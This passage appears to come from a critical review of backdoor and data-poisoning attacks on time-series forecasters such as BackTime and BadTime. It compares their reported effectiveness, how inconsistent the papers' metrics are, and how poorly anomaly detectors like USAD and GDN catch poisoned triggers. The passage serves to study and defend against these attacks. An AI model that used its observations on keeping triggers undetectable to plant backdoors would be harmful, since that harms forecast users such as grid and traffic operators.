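At a sensor where BackTime's limits are 20 vehicles for the trigger and 40 for the false surge, an attacker who reported counts 40 vehicles too high for twenty minutes would probably get much of the same rise from an unpoisoned model. BackTime roughly halves the size of the false readings needed and lets them average out to zero, which makes them less obvious. It also makes the surge peak and subside on schedule. These advantages may not justify the trouble of poisoning a dataset and hoping that the right victim downloads it.

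The reply is much stronger for long horizons. A clean model has learned that the effect of a brief bump in the readings soon fades. BadTime's 28 false readings shape the first 396 steps of a 720-step forecast, and it is hard to see how 28 false readings could do that to a clean model. But BadTime's changes need not be small, because its smoothness penalty does not apply to jumps of up to 0.8 standard deviations between neighbouring readings, and its range penalty only keeps values within the variable's historical limits.

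Preparing everything in advance is a clearer advantage for BadTime than for BackTime, because BadTime's trigger is fixed, while a BackTime attacker must still run the trigger generator.

Researchers could test how much a backdoor helps an attacker by allowing the same number of false readings, of the same size, and setting the same target pattern, once with a backdoored model and once with a clean one. None of the four attack papers reports this experiment. *Mind the Intention* compares backdoors with a test-time attack, but on a different type of forecaster.

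### Tampering outside the laboratory

People have falsified traffic and energy data by cruder means than backdoor attacks. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert published a video of a handcart carrying 99 phones through Berlin. The phones made Google Maps show a traffic jam on nearly empty streets. In 2010, the FBI reported that people had reprogrammed smart meters in Puerto Rico to record too little electricity, and it suspected employees of the utility and former employees of the manufacturer.

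Both cases show that outsiders or insiders can get false readings into a live system. They also support the sceptical view, since neither required a sabotaged model. A trigger requires the attacker to choose exact values for particular five-minute intervals, which Weckert did not do. The meter fraud came closer to what a backdoor attacker needs because it gave people lasting control over recorded values, but its purpose was to lower bills.

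The attack papers suggest ways into the feed but describe no case of anyone using them against a forecaster. *Mind the Intention* points out that consumers and outside vendors run many solar panels and batteries, using varied equipment with known weaknesses.

Nobody seems to have reported a backdoor in a deployed forecasting model. Nguyen and colleagues describe the closest case, a contest on forecasting models for space operations. The organisers planted fixed triggers in the models and asked participants to find and reconstruct them. Participants also received clean data and clean models of the same design, which a real victim would rarely have.

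The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because victims rarely look for such backdoors and a false forecast can pass for an ordinary mistake. Without known cases, though, the argument for worrying about these attacks rests on experiments with recorded data.

### Does BackTime work?

The published results differ most for BackTime, which all the later papers use as a baseline. Its own tests and BadTime's share two datasets. The table shows how much closer the forecasts came to the attacker's pattern with BackTime than with an unpoisoned model.

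| Dataset | 12 steps, BackTime paper | 96 steps, BadTime paper |
|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 45% | 6% |
| Weather | 84% | 13% |

Each figure is an average over the models in that paper, three for BackTime and six for BadTime. The long-horizon results look worse when the models are considered separately. In 14 of the 42 combinations of dataset and model that Xiang and colleagues tested, the model poisoned with BackTime produced forecasts farther from the pattern than an unpoisoned model did. BackTime cut the distance by more than 20% in only five combinations, all with TSMixer or TimeMixer. Its best result was with TSMixer on ETTh1, where the distance fell from 1.009 to 0.547.

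BadTime's target error also covers the 44 steps after the pattern, but this explains only a small part of the gap. By the earlier rough estimate for TimesNet on ETTh1, the 52 pattern steps account for nearly four fifths of an unpoisoned model's distance, so a fall of 7% overall would mean about 9% within the pattern.

The BadTime tests also changed BackTime's task by using BadTime's target variable and pattern, so BackTime had to attack one variable over 52 steps instead of 30% of the variables over seven steps. The two patterns seem to start at different levels. BackTime adds its pattern to the last clean reading, whereas BadTime's formulas write the same values into every poisoned window. BackTime's trigger generator was not designed to train a model to forecast a jump to a fixed level, as BadTime's pattern requires.

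*Mind the Intention* gives a reason to doubt that the long horizon alone defeats BackTime. Its forecasts also cover 96 steps, yet BackTime roughly quadrupled the cost gap on voltage control and, by the estimate given earlier, distorted the forecasts about as much as BadTime did. This shows that BackTime can have a large effect on a 96-step forecast under some conditions. It doesn't prove that the backdoor worked as designed, because a forecast can move a long way without following the intended pattern. The data, the victim model and the patterns all differ from those in the BadTime tests, and any of them could explain the difference in BackTime's results.

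### Numbers that look alike

Comparing target errors across these papers can be misleading, because similar values can reflect opposite outcomes. On ETTm1, BackTime has an average target error of 0.805 in the study by Nguyen and colleagues and 0.819 against TimesNet in the BadTime paper. The backdoor worked in the first case, since Lin and colleagues found that unpoisoned models were an average of 2.58 away from their pattern on this dataset. It failed against TimesNet, which had a lower error of 0.777 when unpoisoned.

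A difference in units explains the coincidence. The 12-step studies appear to report errors in the dataset's original units, while the BadTime paper divides each variable by its standard deviation. On ETTm1, the clean error is about 1.1 in the 12-step studies and 0.38 in the BadTime paper, even though the 12-step task is easier.

Errors reported in original units cannot be meaningfully averaged across datasets because they have no common scale, for example an error of 15 vehicles on PEMS03 and an error of 1 on ETTm1. Expressing errors in standard deviations solves this, but it obscures how much they matter to whoever uses the forecast.

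Poisoning rates are not comparable either, since BackTime's 3% counts edited moments and BadTime's 10% counts complete poisoned windows.

### BackTime against a fixed random trigger

Three papers compare BackTime against a random trigger that stays the same for every input. The table shows average target errors, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Paper | Random, PEMS03 | BackTime, PEMS03 | Random, Weather | BackTime, Weather |
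|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 21.99 | 17.52 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| TimeGuard | 17.77 | 14.20 | 14.99 | 15.91 |
| TDBA | 23.26 | 22.04 | 13.42 | 23.22 |

TimeGuard, a later study by a different group, reproduces BackTime's advantage over the random trigger on PEMS03. BackTime's error is 20% lower than the random trigger's in both papers. Its average error fell from 17.52 in the original paper to 14.20 in TimeGuard, and about 86% of that fall came from replacing Autoformer with SimpleTM, which learned the backdoor more closely. On FEDformer and TimesNet, the two models that both groups tested, BackTime's average error was 17.4 in the original paper and 16.8 in TimeGuard.

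On Weather, BackTime was 35% better than the random trigger in its own tests, but 6% worse in the TimeGuard study and 73% worse in the TDBA paper. The TDBA figure exaggerates the reversal, because the tests put the pattern at positions that each BackTime attack had not been trained to produce, but this problem does not affect the TimeGuard result.

The random triggers also differed. Lin and colleagues put theirs at randomly chosen moments, while Liu and colleagues used the hard-to-forecast moments that BackTime selects. In the TimeGuard study, the random trigger may have replaced the readings outright, which would make it easier to learn and much easier to spot. So the attacks behind the 17.77 and 14.20 on PEMS03 may not have been equally hard to spot.

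The most useful comparison would change only the shape of the trigger and keep the poisoned timestamps, size limit and victim model the same. No one has run it yet. For now, the evidence that BackTime's learned triggers beat a random one is fairly good for PEMS03 and poor for Weather.

### What the anomaly detectors found

Most claims that these attacks are hard to notice are based on two anomaly detectors, USAD and GDN. USAD learns to reconstruct normal data and flags any stretch it reconstructs poorly. GDN learns which variables are related, predicts each one from the others' recent values, and flags readings that are far from the prediction. *Mind the Intention* uses USAD and a third detector, FCVAE, which also works by reconstruction but takes into account the frequencies in the series.

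The usual measure of a detector's performance is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Paper running the test | Detector | AUC for BackTime | AUC for the paper's own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | USAD | 0.50–0.54 | – |
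| BackTime | GDN | 0.53–0.65 | – |
| TDBA | USAD | 0.53–0.57 | 0.49–0.53 |
| BadTime | USAD | 0.43–0.70 | 0.44–0.58 |
| BadTime | GDN | 0.58–0.80 | 0.50–0.63 |
| GridTroj | USAD | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| GridTroj | FCVAE | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Each range covers several datasets, and each value from the BadTime paper is an average over six models. Each later paper reports that BackTime is easier to detect than its own attack, with small exceptions such as the graph version of TDBA on PEMS03 (0.531 against 0.528). *Mind the Intention* also reports that BadTime is easier to detect than GridTroj, at 0.52 with USAD and 0.61 with FCVAE.

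This could be progress, since the later attacks were partly designed to be less conspicuous, or it could arise because authors tune their own attack more carefully than a rival's. No independent group has run the same detectors on all four attacks.

A more basic problem with the TDBA comparison is that Liu and colleagues may have copied the BackTime scores for PEMS03 and PEMS08 from the wrong columns. They give 0.5279 and 0.5389, the same two numbers that Lin and colleagues report for what appear to be ETTm1 and Weather, and both are unlikely to match by coincidence.

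### Different things under inspection

The detectors were run on different kinds of data. Lin and colleagues trained them on the clean test set and searched the poisoned training set for altered stretches. Liu and colleagues did much the same but counted only the trigger as an anomaly.

Xiang and colleagues ran the detectors on the data that each attack would expose to its victim. BackTime's victim would see a series containing both the triggers and the false patterns, while BadTime's would see only the triggered inputs, because the attacker uses the false patterns only in training. This is a reasonable way to compare two complete attacks, but it does not show that BadTime's trigger is harder to detect than BackTime's. If BackTime also kept the 52-step pattern from the main experiments, as seems likely, its false patterns were much longer than in the original seven-step attack, which alone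 could explain some of its higher detection scores.

Even the highest AUC, 0.80 for BackTime with GDN on ETTh2, would have been of little use to an operator. When Xiang and colleagues set the alarm threshold to flag 5% of clean data, the alarm caught only 5.8% of the altered data. Most altered items apparently scored as more suspicious than a typical clean item, but less suspicious than the most unusual clean ones. If the alarm judges every hourly reading, a 5% rate means more than one false alarm a day. The highest catch rate for BackTime on any dataset, averaged over the models, was about 13%.

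### The value of a control

An AUC near 0.5 may mean that the attack is well hidden or that the detector can't detect anything. In the BackTime paper, USAD's F1-score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was exactly zero on four of the five datasets. The detector found no altered data at its chosen threshold, and without a control readers can't tell why.

Xiang and colleagues added the missing control by shifting the readings where BadTime writes its trigger by three standard deviations, away from the variable's average, and running the detectors again. GDN's AUC rose to between 0.74 and 1.00, and USAD's to between 0.63 and 0.94. On ETTh2, GDN caught 99.9% of the shifted inputs at the 5% threshold. Its score of 0.54 for BadTime on the same dataset therefore reflects, at least in part, how hard the trigger is to detect.

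The control is less reassuring elsewhere. On Weather, USAD caught only about a fifth of the shifted inputs, so its failure to detect BadTime there is weak evidence that the attack is well hidden. On the Exchange data, GDN had an AUC of 0.94 for the control but caught only 4.4% of it at the 5% threshold, which is less than chance. The control's shift of three standard deviations is also fifteen times BackTime's limit for a trigger step. Testing a series of smaller shifts would show the smallest shift each detector can catch and how far below that size the real triggers lie.

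*Mind the Intention* has no deliberate control, but one of its baselines partly serves as one. The cost-oriented poisoning attack CODP, which alters half of the training examples, scored 0.78 with the detector USAD and 0.82 with the detector FCVAE, so both can evidently recognise heavy poisoning.

### Checks that need no detector

*Mind the Intention* checked the attacks against simple physical rules, which can be applied without a neural network. BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced solar output at night or wind power that did not fit the wind speed, while GridTroj produced almost no obvious violations. The paper gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how often a grid operator would catch the two older attacks this way.

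BadTime's range penalty does not prevent such mistakes, because a midday solar reading is within the historical limits at any hour.

Traffic counts also have constraints that a trigger could violate. BackTime's zero-sum penalty pushes each trigger to include decreases as well as increases. If the last clean reading on a quiet road was ten vehicles, a trigger step of −15 would produce a count of −5 unless the code cuts it off at zero. Counts at neighbouring sensors should roughly agree when no ramp lies between them, and a trigger written into a scattered 30% of sensors could disrupt that agreement. Neither of the two papers on attacking traffic forecasts reports checking for such violations.
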